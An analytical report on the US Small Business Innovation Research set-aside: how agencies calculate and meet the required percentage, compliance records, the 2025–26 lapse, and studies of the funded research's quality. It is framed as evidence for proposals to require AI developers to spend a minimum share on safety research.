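# Research quality under the US small business research set-aside (SBIR), and what it implies for required AI safety research

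## How the SBIR set-aside works and how its results are studied

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program requires large US federal research agencies to spend a fixed percentage of their outside research money on small companies. Congress created it in 1982. In fiscal year 2022, the latest with published totals, agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). Another $662.3 million went through a related program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), which funds projects that a small company carries out jointly with a university or other nonprofit research institution.

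Under a set-aside law, an agency with weak proposals must set aside the same percentage as an agency with strong ones, so research quality may suffer. Congress worried about this when it voted to double the percentage in the *Small Business Research and Development Enhancement Act of 1992*. It ordered the Comptroller General, who heads its audit agency, to find out whether any agency showed a "demonstrable reduction in research quality" and, if so, whether a bigger set-aside would harm that agency's research programs. The Secretary of Defense had to answer much the same question for his own department.

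Some people who work on AI risks want a law requiring AI developers to devote a minimum share of their research money, staff or computing power to safety. SBIR has operated under a roughly similar rule for more than forty years, so its record is evidence about what such a law might achieve.

### What agencies must set aside

The duty falls on every federal agency whose extramural research budget exceeds $100 million, apart from the intelligence agencies. Extramural research is research that outsiders do with federal money, mostly universities and companies. Title 15 of the U.S. Code defines the budget by subtraction: take everything the agency commits to research in a year, and remove what its own employees spend in government-owned, government-operated facilities. (The Department of Energy also leaves out nuclear weapons and naval reactor work.)

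An agency must spend at least 3.2 percent of what remains on SBIR. Agencies with extramural budgets above $1 billion must spend a further 0.45 percent on STTR. For example, an agency that commits $2 billion to research, including $500 million in its own laboratories, has an extramural budget of $1.5 billion. It must give small companies at least $48 million through SBIR and $6.75 million through STTR. Nobody can work out an agency's extramural budget from the annual spending laws alone because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the money can come from several accounts that may also pay for in-house research and for things other than research.

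Eleven agencies run SBIR programs: the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Transportation, plus the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Six of them (Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, NASA and the National Science Foundation) also run STTR programs. Defense and Health and Human Services together accounted for more than three-fourths of SBIR funding in fiscal 2019, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs*.

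The set-aside comes out of existing research budgets, as a 2025 committee report of the U.S. House of Representatives states, so each SBIR dollar is a dollar that another outside researcher might have received. The cost of running the program was also disputed at the start. A passage in the House committee reports on H.R. 4326, the House version of the original bill, put administrative costs at $193 million over five years, which agencies would have to absorb from their research budgets, and called the bill "in effect" a tax on research.

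Two further rules limit how an agency can meet its quota. Contracts that small companies win in ordinary competitions do not count towards it, and the share an agency takes from its basic research budget cannot exceed the overall percentage.

The percentage has only ever gone up.

| Fiscal years | Minimum SBIR share | Law that set it |
|---|---|---|
| From 1983, in steps | 0.2, 0.6, 1, then 1.25 percent | 1982 act |
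| 1993–1994 | 1.5 percent | 1992 act |
| 1995–1996 | 2.0 percent | 1992 act |
| 1997–2011 | 2.5 percent | 1992 act |
| 2012–2016 | 2.6 percent, rising by 0.1 a year to 3.0 | 2011 act |
| 2017 onwards | 3.2 percent | 2011 act |

The original *Small Business Innovation Development Act of 1982* set a lower starting rate, 0.1 percent, for agencies with extramural budgets above $10 billion. The later increases came through the SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Act of 2011, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill (Congressional Research Service, 2014). A 2026 law renewed the program until September 2031, after a six-month lapse, and left the rate at 3.2 percent (Congressional Research Service, *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*, 2026).

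### One project through three phases

Every agency runs its SBIR program in the same three phases. A hypothetical company with twelve employees qualifies because it is a for-profit business with fewer than 500 employees and mostly American owners. The Navy has published a call for a handheld sensor that finds corrosion under an aircraft's paint, and the company thinks it can build one.

In Phase I, the Navy uses its SBIR money to pay for a feasibility study lasting about six months. The company tests on a laboratory bench whether its method can distinguish corroded painted metal panels from uncorroded ones.

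If the bench test works, the company can compete for a Phase II award, which the Navy also funds from its SBIR money. In this phase, which usually lasts up to two years, the company builds a working prototype of the sensor and tries it on real aircraft. Phase II took 78 percent of SBIR funding in fiscal 2019, although 65 percent of the awards were for Phase I.

SBIR money does not fund Phase III. If the Navy wants sensors for its maintenance crews, it must buy them from another budget, and an airline that wants them pays for them itself. The company keeps a legal advantage from the earlier phases. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) explain in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* that an agency may give the company a Phase III contract without opening it to competitors, and cannot share the company's technical data with a rival that could make the same thing for less. Phase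 III contracts also have no size limit.

The award limits for the first two phases are roughly $300,000 and $2 million. They are adjusted for inflation, so published figures differ. A 2026 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* gives $305,000 and $2 million. *About SBIR and STTR*, from the Small Business Administration, which oversees the program, gives $314,363 and $2,095,748 as of October 2024. The commercial grants site Granted AI reprints the same passage with $323,090 and $2,153,927, probably reflecting a later adjustment. In 1992 the limits were $100,000 and $750,000.

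Agencies can go higher with a waiver, and some do so routinely. In the 2026 call for proposals from the Department of Health and Human Services, the National Cancer Institute allows $700,000 for Phase I and $2.5 million for Phase II.

### Why Congress reserved money for small companies

The 1982 act opens with Congress's reasons for passing it. Congress found that small business was "the principal source of significant innovations in the Nation", but that large companies, universities and government laboratories did the vast majority of federally funded research. It also found that small companies were among the most cost-effective performers of research. Congress made these findings in support of its own bill, and the act cites no studies for them. However, Roland Tibbetts, an official at the National Science Foundation, had run a pilot program of research awards to small companies in the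 late 1970s, because he thought the existing money was in practice open only to larger contractors.

Economists make the more careful argument that a company may decline a project that is worth more to society than it costs. A company invests in an idea when it expects to earn back more than it spends, but much of the value of a new technology goes to others, such as customers who would have paid more than the price or firms that learn from it. Economists call this benefit a spillover. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of working. If it works, the company earns $3 million and everyone else gains $7 million. The company's expected return is $600,000, so it sensibly declines, even though the expected return to society as a whole is $2 million, twice the cost.

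That argument supports subsidies for research in general, which a tax credit could provide without the government having to pick projects. Myers and colleagues argue that SBIR makes sense for a narrower class of ideas, where the agency has information that the market lacks. For example, NASA may know that it needs a lighter robotic arm for spacecraft. The project is small and well defined, but it may well fail, and the private return is too low to attract an investor even after the tax credit. Myers and colleagues also argue that small companies are often the best placed to do such work. An order for a few hundred corrosion sensors could sustain a firm of twelve people but would add little to a large defense contractor's revenue.

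This reasoning justifies paying for good projects that lack private backing, however many there are in a given year. The figure of 3.2 percent does not follow from it, and neither does any other fixed percentage, because a fixed percentage assumes that there are always enough such projects to use the money.

The act also gave the program four goals: to stimulate innovation, to use small companies to meet the government's research needs, to widen participation, and to increase private-sector commercialization of federally funded research. (On participation, the 1982 act named "minority and disadvantaged persons"; the Small Business Administration's *Policy Directives* now refer to "emerging and undercapitalized" companies.) Myers and colleagues place the first two goals at opposite ends of a spectrum. A government that cared only about stimulating innovation might copy Israel's Yozma program,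 which put public money into approved venture capital funds and let the funds choose the companies. SBIR agencies choose the projects themselves, and many of them award contracts for technologies they have largely specified beforehand. Myers and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the program leans towards meeting federal needs.

### Four meanings of quality

People who disagree about whether SBIR pays for good research often mean different things by "good." They may mean scientific merit, which is whether expert reviewers find the idea sound and the team able to carry it out. They may mean additionality, which is the research or results that would not have existed without the award. They may mean usefulness to the agency, so that a sensor counts as good if Navy crews find corrosion with it, even if nobody else buys one. Or they may mean commercial success, such as sales or private investment.

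The hypothetical sensor can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose reviewers rate the proposal highly, the prototype works, and airlines buy thousands of units. But an investor had already offered to pay for the whole project, and the company took the Navy's award because it didn't have to give up any shares. The Navy has also switched to a paint that the sensor can't see through. The project has scientific merit and is a commercial success, but its additionality is close to zero and the Navy has no use for it. If instead no investor had been interested, and the Navy had kept its old paint but needed only sixty units, and no airline had wanted any, the same sensor would be a commercial disappointment. It would also be the kind of project that the economic argument supports funding.

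By law, agencies choosing Phase II projects must consider scientific and technical merit, the agency's program needs and commercial potential. The statutory definition of Phase II does not require them to consider whether a company would do the project without the award. If anything, it favors companies that would, because it counts private investors' funding commitments as evidence of commercial potential, and companies that already have an investor are more likely than most to go ahead anyway. Some investors, though, commit only on condition that the company wins the award. The 1992 act gave commercial potential more weight by making it a consideration in every Phase II decision. Under the 1982 act, private commitments earned a proposal "special consideration" only when it was about equal to a rival on merit.

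Agencies also differ in what they count as success. Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern, who took part in the National Academies' reviews of the program, write in *Issues in Science and Technology* that success at the National Institutes of Health may mean clearance to sell a medical device, while at the Department of Defense it may mean that a small company's component ends up in a system sold by a much larger company. They conclude that no single measure should decide whether SBIR works. That seems right, but with enough measures to choose from, almost any project will succeed on one of them, so the claim that SBIR "works" means little unless the speaker specifies the outcome.

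### How researchers separate the award from the applicant

Additionality is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody can observe what a winning company would have done without its award. Comparing winners with rejected applicants does not solve the problem, because agencies try to pick the best applicants, who would probably have done better anyway.

Many economists avoid this problem with regression discontinuity, a method that compares applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. Suppose ten companies apply and reviewers score each out of 100. The agency funds those that score 80 or more, and five years later a researcher looks up each company's annual sales.

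| Applicant | Score | Award | Sales five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | Yes | $1,100,000 |
| B | 90 | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| C | 86 | Yes | $920,000 |
| D | 83 | Yes | $860,000 |
| E | 81 | Yes | $820,000 |
| F | 79 | No | $580,000 |
| G | 77 | No | $540,000 |
| H | 74 | No | $480,000 |
| I | 70 | No | $400,000 |
| J | 65 | No | $300,000 |

The winners average $940,000 in sales and the losers $460,000, so a simple comparison would put the effect of the award at $480,000. Much of that gap reflects merit, because the winners have higher scores and, within each group, each extra point goes with another $20,000 of sales. E and F make a fairer comparison, since their scores differ by only two points, which may be little more than luck. Their sales differ by $240,000. The researcher can refine this further by drawing one line through the winners and another through the losers, and extending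 both to a score of exactly 80. At that score, the winners' line is at $800,000 and the losers' is at $600,000, so the estimated effect of the award is $200,000.

Real data are much noisier, so researchers pool hundreds or thousands of applicants from many competitions. For the comparison to be valid, the agency must also have followed the ranking. If program managers raise a favorite's score from 79 to 81, companies just above the cutoff will differ from those just below it by more than luck.

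Even when the method works as intended, its estimate applies mainly to companies near the cutoff. Company A scored 95, and every company with a similar score won an award, so the data can't show how A would have done without one. Investors might have funded it right away, in which case the award changed nothing. No company as weak as J received an award, so the data also can't show whether J would have wasted the money. The $200,000 estimate describes companies like E and F, which were near the cutoff. The method is therefore well suited to estimating the effect of a small change in the set-aside percentage, since companies near the cutoff would gain or lose awards. It is much less reliable for predicting what would happen if Congress abolished the program or doubled it.

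## How agencies respond to a fixed percentage

The SBIR law requires agencies to spend money on small companies. An agency that thinks these companies' proposals are worse than the ones they displace can protect the rest of its budget by spending less than it owes or by calculating that it owes less. Both have happened, although it is rarely clear from the records whether an agency meant to shortchange small companies or just kept its accounts differently. The calculation can affect more money than underspending does. In 2015, a disagreement over how NASA had calculated its obligation involved $118 million, more than the combined net shortfall of all eleven agencies from 2006 to 2011.

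### How an agency calculates what it owes

Before an agency can apply the percentage, it has to decide what belongs in its extramural budget. Even the timing is awkward. The law refers to a research "budget" but defines it by obligations, or legal commitments to pay, as John Neumann of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explained in his 2017 testimony *Status of Prior Recommendations*. If Congress gives an agency money in January, the agency signs a research contract in August, and the company receives its payments over the next two years, the money counts in August.

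An agency can't know its total obligations until the fiscal year ends, when it is too late to make more awards. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies generally apply the percentage to their planned budgets instead, and the two figures can differ a lot. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture set aside 2.9 percent of that year's research appropriations, the rate then in force. But its other programs committed $240 million left over from earlier years, which added almost $7 million to what it owed for SBIR. It ended the year at 2.51 percent. The department objected that it had already set aside a share of the old money when Congress first provided it.

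Some programs are exempt by statute, and outsiders find these exemptions hard to check. The Small Business Administration (SBA) judges whether agencies have complied, but according to its *FY15 SBIR STTR Annual Report*, it had no means of validating the exemptions the Department of Energy claimed in 2015. These were worth $5.6 billion, more than 40 percent of the department's extramural research. The Department of Transportation excludes the Federal Aviation Administration when calculating its SBIR requirement. GAO (2013), in *Small Business Research Programs*, asked for the legal basis and classed the exclusion as improper when the department didn't supply one. SBA's 2015 report does cite one, a 1996 appropriations law. The exclusion cut the department's requirement for 2006 to 2011 by almost half, a reduction of $34.7 million, to $43 million.

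Agencies have the most room for judgment in separating in-house from outside work. The agency in the earlier example has an extramural budget of $1.5 billion and owes small companies $48 million. Suppose $300 million of that budget pays contractors who run equipment inside the agency's laboratories, and the agency decides to count them as part of its in-house work. Its extramural budget falls to $1.2 billion and the requirement to $38.4 million. The agency does the same research and still spends 3.2 percent of its extramural budget on small companies, but they get $9.6 million less.

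NASA, for example, reported a much smaller extramural total for 2015 to SBA than to a National Science Foundation survey of federal research spending. The dollar figures below are approximate.

| NASA in fiscal 2015 | Using the total NASA gave SBA | Using the total in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Extramural research | $4.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| SBIR requirement at 2.9 percent | $143 million | $276 million |
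| Actual SBIR spending | $158 million | $158 million |
| SBIR share | 3.19 percent | 1.66 percent |

NASA exceeded the minimum on the first total and missed it by $118 million on the second. The two totals differed mainly by $1.6 billion for support contractors working at or near NASA's centers and $2.6 billion in purchases and administrative costs for in-house projects. NASA argued that the statutory definition let it treat all of this as in-house. SBA replied that money for support contractors and procurement is extramural, and that NASA had no authority to exempt any of it. SBA seems to have the better argument on the contractors, since they are not federal employees. Even so, SBA recorded NASA's compliance as impossible to determine.

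Agencies also have some discretion over what counts as SBIR spending. The National Science Foundation's awards came to 2.75 percent in 2015. The agency reached 2.9 percent by also counting $7.7 million for related activities, including technical help for the companies and travel for outside proposal reviewers.

An agency can also make its set-aside too large by mistakenly counting costs as extramural. GAO's *Federal Research* (1998) reports that in 1997 the foundation's inspector general found more than $100 million of costs wrongly included in its extramural budget.

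Congress has argued mostly about the percentage, but which research spending it applies to can matter more. GAO calculated that applying the 2011 rate to all federal research at the participating agencies, including in-house work, would have raised the total SBIR requirement by 63 percent. The increase from 2.5 to 3.2 percent that Congress phased in after 2011 raised the requirement by 28 percent for a given budget.

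### Whether agencies spend what they owe

The 2011 reauthorization required GAO to review compliance. GAO reported in 2013 that eight of the eleven agencies had not consistently met the SBIR requirement between 2006 and 2011. NASA and the Departments of Defense and Transportation each met it in only two of the six years. Most agencies that missed the target in a given year fell at least 5 percent short.

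Over the whole period, though, the agencies spent $13.04 billion of the $13.12 billion they calculated they were required to spend, a shortfall of only $80 million, or 0.6 percent. Seven agencies spent more than their total requirement for the period, while the Department of Defense spent $186 million less than its requirement.

Program managers gave GAO fairly mundane reasons for missing the target in a given year. Congress often passes spending bills months late (in fiscal 2011, many agencies waited until April), and some managers delay awards until they know their final budgets. The awards an agency chooses may not add up to the exact amount it is required to spend. NASA officials added that a company can become too large to qualify by merging with another when it is too late in the year to choose a replacement. Many agencies can carry unspent money into the next year, so they often spend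 the missing amount later.

Later results are uneven.

| Fiscal year | SBIR compliance |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Three agencies fell short |
| 2015 | Eight of the nine agencies with usable data complied; Defense and the Environmental Protection Agency did not submit the data |
| 2018 | Six of ten civilian agencies did not comply |
| 2019 | Four of ten civilian agencies did not comply; Defense spent 3.04 percent against a required 3.2 |

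The figures for 2012 and 2019 come from the Congressional Research Service. Those for 2015 come from GAO's May 2017 review, which appears to be its latest on spending compliance. GAO's newest report on the program, from November 2026, covers foreign risks and data tracking. Since 2017 the main evidence has been SBA's own annual reports, which tend to arrive late; the report for 2018 reached Congress in 2021.

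Compliance improved after 2011, and GAO said so in the title of its 2016 review. Six agencies failed in 2018, but only Transportation, at 1.75 percent, was far below the minimum, according to SSTI, an organization that follows state and federal technology programs. Health and Human Services, Agriculture and Education narrowly missed it, each spending between 3.15 and 3.18 percent. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency failed because the totals they gave SBA differed from their survey totals by more than 15 percent.

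The Department of Defense is a more serious exception, because it runs the largest program. It spent 3.04 percent in 2019, about $83 million less than required. In March 2019, the department had already asked Congress to change how the requirement is calculated. It told GAO that the change would make it compliant without altering how much it had to spend.

### The dispute over a "tax on research"

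Opponents in 1982 called the set-aside a tax on research, and some officials still do. When the Department of Agriculture explained its 2015 shortfall to SBA, it described "taxing" its research appropriations and said it had no legal power to tax the leftover money again.

Universities compete for the same extramural money, and Kate Hudson of the Association of American Universities told Zhang (2026, *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*) that higher education has historically opposed larger set-asides. The argument for this position is that if an agency already funds the best proposals it receives, reserving money for one class of applicant forces it to reject some better proposals in favor of worse ones, and a higher percentage forces it to do so more often. When GAO asked agency officials about extending the percentage to all research, several also worried that it could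 limit resources for their other research programs.

Administering SBIR adds to the cost. Agencies generally had to pay for this from other accounts until 2013, when a pilot program let them use up to 3 percent of SBIR funds for some administrative expenses. The Department of Energy told GAO that 70 to 100 people outside its SBIR office worked on the program part-time. The total administrative cost is unknown because agencies don't track it.

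Supporters of the set-aside, like Congress in 1982, reject the assumption that agencies were already funding the best proposals. If agencies were overlooking good small companies out of habit, or because large contractors knew how to use the funding process to their advantage, a set-aside could raise the quality of the research agencies fund.

Agencies received 17,158 proposals for Phase I SBIR awards in 2015 and funded 2,870 of them, or 17 percent, according to SBA. They could therefore turn down weak proposals, but the funding rate doesn't show whether the winners were better than the university projects that lost out. The rate ranged from 7 percent at the Department of Education to 27 percent at NASA, although both had to set aside the same percentage. To settle the dispute, one would have to compare the weakest SBIR awards with the best projects that the same agency turned down outside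 the program.

The agencies' spending suggests that most lean towards the universities' side. The law sets only a minimum, so an agency that thought SBIR was its best use of money could spend far more. Yet total spending from 2006 to 2011 came within 1 percent of the requirement. Only the Departments of Homeland Security and Education exceeded theirs by more than 20 percent, and both ran small programs. Some of the extra spending elsewhere is a safety margin. NASA told SBA that it routinely reserves more than it needs in case some planned awards fall through. However, the spending is weak evidence about quality, because agency staff might have other reasons to stay near the minimum. Many small awards take more work to manage than a few big ones, and staff can fund a small company they like through ordinary competitions.

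In the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, the stimulus law, Congress itself exempted the act's funding for the National Institutes of Health from the SBIR and STTR percentages. The main research appropriation was $8.2 billion, so at the 2.5 percent then in force the exemption cost SBIR up to about $205 million. Congress gave no reason in the act.

### What happened when the mandate lapsed

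The program's legal authority expired on September 30, 2025, and no agency had to spend anything on SBIR until the president signed the law renewing it on April 13, 2026.

New awards largely stopped. In December the Congressional Research Service reported that existing awards were continuing, but agencies had stopped issuing calls for proposals and suspended the selection and funding of new projects. The National Institutes of Health withdrew its open calls and kept reviewing applications it had already received, but made no new awards, according to Michell's *FEDERAL ALERT*, a notice from the consultancy Leyton. The Department of Defense let pending awards go ahead only if it still had money from fiscal 2025, according to AIP's science policy news service, FYI. A Senate Small Business Committee briefing had predicted that more than 10,000 small businesses would lose their defense contracts,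 which seems to have been too pessimistic, since existing awards continued.

It is harder to find out what happened to the money. Erin Neal, a lobbyist who works with companies that hold Defense and NASA awards, told Zhang that after Congress passed spending bills in January, the Department of Defense began "threatening" to move its SBIR and STTR funds to other purposes. One would expect this from an agency that spends the minimum because it has to. But Neal's clients had a stake in the outcome, and she described a threat rather than a transfer.

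No agency seems to have announced a substitute program for similar companies, but nobody appears to have checked whether small companies won more ordinary grants and contracts than usual. Neal said her clients were "running on fumes" and often could not switch to other defense funding, because that funding tends to require technology that is closer to being ready for use.

The lapse removed agencies' authority to run SBIR as well as their duty to run it, so even officials who wanted to expand the program could not make new awards. Agencies could still use ordinary grants and contracts, but replacing SBIR with them would have meant designing new competitions for a gap that might last only a few weeks. The lapse therefore does not show that agencies would abandon small companies if the law let them.

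Agencies also had good reason to wait. The House had voted in September 2025 to extend the program for a year, so renewal looked likely. The Department of Defense has two years to commit much of its research money, so it could hold back SBIR funds and use them later. Some awards would have been late anyway because many agencies did not receive their final budgets until January. According to *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (Host, 2026), the Air Force Research Laboratory was awarding contracts again by June 2026.

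A better test would remove the requirement to fund small companies but still allow agencies to do so. The 2009 exemption came closer to that, since the National Institutes of Health could still have chosen to spend stimulus money on small companies.

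## How good the reserved research is

A set-aside does not harm research quality as long as the weakest project it funds is worth at least as much as the best project the agency turns down elsewhere. If the weakest reserved project is worth less, the agency would do better to fund the rejected one instead, but the law prevents it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the reserved share matters. An agency has $100 million and every project costs $1 million, so it can fund 100. It ranks ordinary applicants, mostly universities, on one list and small companies on another. The best ordinary project is worth $3 million to society, and each project after that is worth $10,000 less than the last. The best small-company project is worth $2.3 million, and the value drops with each project by $10,000 if the pool of small companies is deep or by $50,000 if it is thin.

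If an agency could fund the best 100 projects from either list, it would choose 15 small-company projects from the deep pool, or five from the thin one. The losses below are relative to that choice.

| Share reserved | Best ordinary project refused | Weakest reserved project, deep pool | Weakest reserved project, thin pool | Loss, deep pool | Loss, thin pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $2.03 million | $2.28 million | $2.20 million | None | None |
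| 10 percent | $2.10 million | $2.21 million | $1.85 million | None | $0.65 million |
| 33 percent | $2.33 million | $1.98 million | $0.70 million | $3.24 million | $22.96 million |

Reserving 3 percent causes no loss with either pool. With the thin pool, raising the share from 10 to 33 percent makes the loss 35 times as large. The loss grows faster than the share because each additional reserved project ranks lower on the small-company list and displaces a better ordinary project than the last one did.

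If this agency had instead been ignoring small companies altogether, as SBIR's supporters say agencies tended to do before 1982, reserving 3 percent would raise the total value of its research by $0.7 million to $0.8 million.

The example also shows why average quality is a poor guide. When the agency chooses freely from the deep pool, its 15 small-company projects average $2.23 million in value and its 85 ordinary projects average $2.58 million. Yet replacing any funded project with an unfunded one would not improve the portfolio. Most published evidence on SBIR compares averages.

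### NIH awards to small companies and to universities

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) could test the condition almost directly. Its expert panels give each proposal a priority score, and it based its review of SBIR proposals on the system it uses for R01 grants. The R01 is NIH's most common research grant and goes mainly to academics. NIH could therefore compare the worst-scoring SBIR proposal that one of its institutes funded with the best-scoring R01 proposal that the same institute refused. The scores might need some adjustment, since some panels can be more generous than others.

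Nobody seems to have published that comparison. The National Academies, a private institution that advises the country on science, asked NIH for priority scores to use in their *Assessment of the SBIR and STTR Programs* (2022). NIH withheld them because of confidentiality concerns, although it had given similar data to other researchers.

Success rates are easier to find but are weaker evidence of research quality. Between fiscal 2000 and 2018, about 3,000 companies won an NIH award with their first application and 17,600 did not, a success rate of around 15 percent. Like the government-wide rate for 2015, this rate shows only that the agency could be selective.

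The committee instead compared the results of SBIR and STTR awards with those of R01 grants. It took companies that received their first NIH Phase II award under SBIR or STTR between 2010 and 2015, and checked NIH's public database for patents, clinical studies and publications linked to the awards. It did the same for R01 grants from those years.

| Outcome in NIH's database | SBIR and STTR Phase II | R01 |
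|---|---|---|
| At least one patent | 6.5 percent | 5 percent |
| At least one clinical study | 7.4 percent | 8 percent |
| At least one publication | 42 percent | 97 percent |

After adjusting for scientific field and year, the committee found no statistically significant difference between SBIR awards and R01 grants in patents or clinical studies per dollar. R01 grants produced far more publications.

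The figures probably understate the small companies' patents. Grant recipients are supposed to report their patents to NIH, but many don't. The committee searched patent office records for patents that acknowledge NIH funding, and found that only 30 percent of the SBIR and STTR awards behind them had a matching report at NIH, compared with 64 percent of other NIH grants. If those rates also apply to the awards in the table, the true shares with a patent would be about 22 percent for small companies and 8 percent for R01 grants. Some NIH institutes also do not let companies spend SBIR money on clinical trials, which lowers the count of clinical studies.

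Other features of the comparison favor SBIR. The sample included only companies that had reached Phase II, so it left out projects that ended after Phase I. The committee also counted patents without weighing their importance, and a program with commercial aims can be expected to produce more patents than university research. An earlier National Academies report on SBIR at NIH rejected comparisons with R01 grants because the two have such different objectives.

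That seems too strict. The same institutes pay for both out of the same budgets, and they need some way to compare the two to decide how to divide the money. The answer depends heavily on how much a publication is worth. Someone who mainly wants patents and clinical studies can conclude that the average reserved dollar does as well as the average R01 dollar, and possibly better, while someone who mainly wants findings that other scientists can read and build on would conclude that it does worse.

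The committee also estimated what additional money buys, which is a closer measure of the weakest project's quality. Each NIH institute reserves a fixed percentage of its outside research budget, so when Congress gives an institute more money, its small-company program grows automatically. The committee tracked how later results changed as this funding rose, using as a comparison companies that had applied to the same institute but never won. It estimated that one more patent cost about $1.5 million of SBIR and STTR money, one more clinical trial $2.5 million and one more publication $715,000. The committee cites estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 per additional publication for R01 grants.

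The nearest comparison for patents is an estimate by Azoulay and colleagues, also cited by the committee, that an extra $10 million of NIH funding of all kinds leads to 2.7 private-sector patents, or about $3.7 million per patent. SBIR's cost per patent looks much lower, but the Azoulay figure omits patents held by universities, and the SBIR figure omits what private investors spent on the same inventions.

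These estimates deserve some caution because an institute's R01 budget usually grows at the same time as its SBIR budget, and small companies may benefit from the extra university research. It also looks odd that more SBIR funding was associated with fewer trademarks. The committee suggests that funded companies may have taken out patents instead, but the National Academies' summary of the report lists trademarks among the results that more funding would increase.

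### Whether quality fell as the percentage rose

If there were too few good small companies, research quality should have dropped as Congress raised the SBIR share from 2.5 percent in 2011 to 3.2 percent in 2017. No published study appears to have tested this. The R01 comparison covers awards from 2010 to 2015, when the share rose to 2.9 percent, but the committee reported those years together.

There is some indirect evidence that the applicant pool did not get worse. The National Academies committee used an index that predicts whether a company will go public or sell for more than $10 million within six years, based on facts available around its founding. For example, companies score higher if they register in Delaware or apply for a patent in their first year. First-time applicants to NIH's small-company programs scored better over time, and those NIH funded scored better than those it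 rejected. However, the index measures whether a company looks like a promising startup, and such a company can still propose mediocre science.

All the evidence also comes from shares between 0.2 and 3.2 percent. Even strong evidence that SBIR meets the condition at 3.2 percent would be weak evidence about a share of 10 or 33 percent, since both the reserved projects and the ones they displace would be different.

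### Benefits to other inventors

Counting only what a funded company produces leaves out spillovers, which are hard to trace. Competitors who improve on a company's battery membrane, for example, may never cite the original work, so a researcher who follows citations will miss some of the benefit.

*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) measured these wider effects for the Department of Energy's grants to small companies. An earlier version of the study provided much of the evidence for the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Energy* (2020), which describes the method. The department publishes about 60 research topics a year for small companies. Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of each topic with the abstracts of existing patents to identify the classes of technology the department was funding. They then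 counted new patents in those classes, whoever filed them.

The department may choose technologies that are about to take off anyway, in which case patents would rise after the grants even if the grants achieved nothing. Myers and Lanahan avoided this problem by using state matching grants, which some states give to companies that win federal SBIR awards. In *Approximating Exogenous Variation in R&D*, Lanahan and Feldman (2018) studied two such programs, in Kentucky and North Carolina. Both offered the money without a further competition to Phase I winners eligible to compete for Phase II.

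Suppose the department spends $1 million on battery membranes and $1 million on turbine coatings. The membrane companies happen to be in a state with a matching program, so they receive another $200,000, regardless of how promising membranes look to the state. The coating companies receive nothing extra. If patenting then grows faster in membranes than in coatings, and the same pattern appears across thousands of technology classes, the extra money is the likely cause.

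Myers and Lanahan found that for every patent the grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more. About 60 percent of these additional patents came from inventors in the United States. Many of the additional patents were in areas quite different from the ones the department had targeted.

The ratio depends on the method. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* describes the earlier version, in which each patent by a recipient led to 0.5 to 2.5 more by others in the United States. The low figure counts only patents that closely match the department's topics, and the high figure includes loosely related ones. Inventors in the recipients' states patented more, but inventors in other states patented less in the targeted technologies, possibly because they expected others to patent first.

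The cost per patent also depends heavily on which patents are counted. The earlier version, which counted only the recipients' own patents, put it at about $1 million under the loose definition and $3.5 million under the strict one. The department can get inventions fairly cheaply, but it pays a good deal more for the particular ones it asked for.

A ratio of three to one makes SBIR projects look much more valuable than the recipients' patents alone would suggest. It doesn't show that they are more valuable than the research they displace, which has spillovers too. Spillovers from university research could well be larger, because university scientists publish nearly everything they do. The state money also came on top of the federal budget, so no federal project lost funding to pay for it. And it went to companies that had already won SBIR awards, so the study measures the effect of giving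 winners more money, while raising the set-aside would mostly fund companies that had been losing.

### Awardees at the National Science Foundation

The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the National Science Foundation* (2023) compares 901 companies that won their first award from the foundation between 2000 and 2015 with 901 companies that never won an SBIR or STTR award from any agency. The committee found the second group in federal registers of businesses seeking government contracts, grants or loans. It matched each awardee with a company of similar age, size, industry, location and access to credit, and also accounted for earlier patents and federal contracts.

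| Share of companies that | Awardees | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published a paper before the award | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Ever published a paper | 8.2 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Patented before the award | 3.3 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Patented in the award year or later | 25.6 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Raised money from venture capital or individual investors | 16.0 percent | 2.9 percent |
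| Went public or found a buyer | 1.4 percent | 0.4 percent |

The awardees did more of almost everything, but their individual papers and patents were not clearly better. Among companies that published, awardees' papers received an average of 11.1 citations from other papers, compared with 8.9 for the matched companies. With so few companies, that difference could easily be chance. Other inventors did not cite the awardees' patents significantly more often either.

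Selection probably explains a good part of the gap. An engineering firm that wants to inspect bridges for the government could match an awardee on age, size, industry and location without having anything to patent. An awardee had to persuade the foundation's reviewers that it had a good idea for a new technology. Awardees were already almost four times as likely as the matched firms to have patented before they received any money, and nearly eight times as likely afterwards. The award may have caused some of that increase, but companies that are about to patent are also more likely to apply.

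The equal publication rates before the award are more reassuring, though young companies have had little time to publish. The committee concluded that it could not separate the effect of the money from the foundation's skill in choosing companies or from the prestige of winning. Rejected applicants would have made a much better comparison group, since they also had ideas and wanted funding. In 2011, Congress required agencies to file data on applicants with the Small Business Administration, but the foundation had not done so, according to the committee.

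However, among companies that had raised outside investment, 19 percent of awardees failed, compared with 8 percent of the matched companies. The gap became statistically significant once the committee adjusted for year, industry and state. The committee suggests that the foundation may be choosing riskier projects with larger potential rewards. It may also be choosing some weaker companies, and a sample with only 26 matched companies is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

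Even a perfect version of this comparison could show only that the foundation picks good small companies. It could not compare them with the university scientists who might otherwise have received the money, because those scientists are not in the sample.

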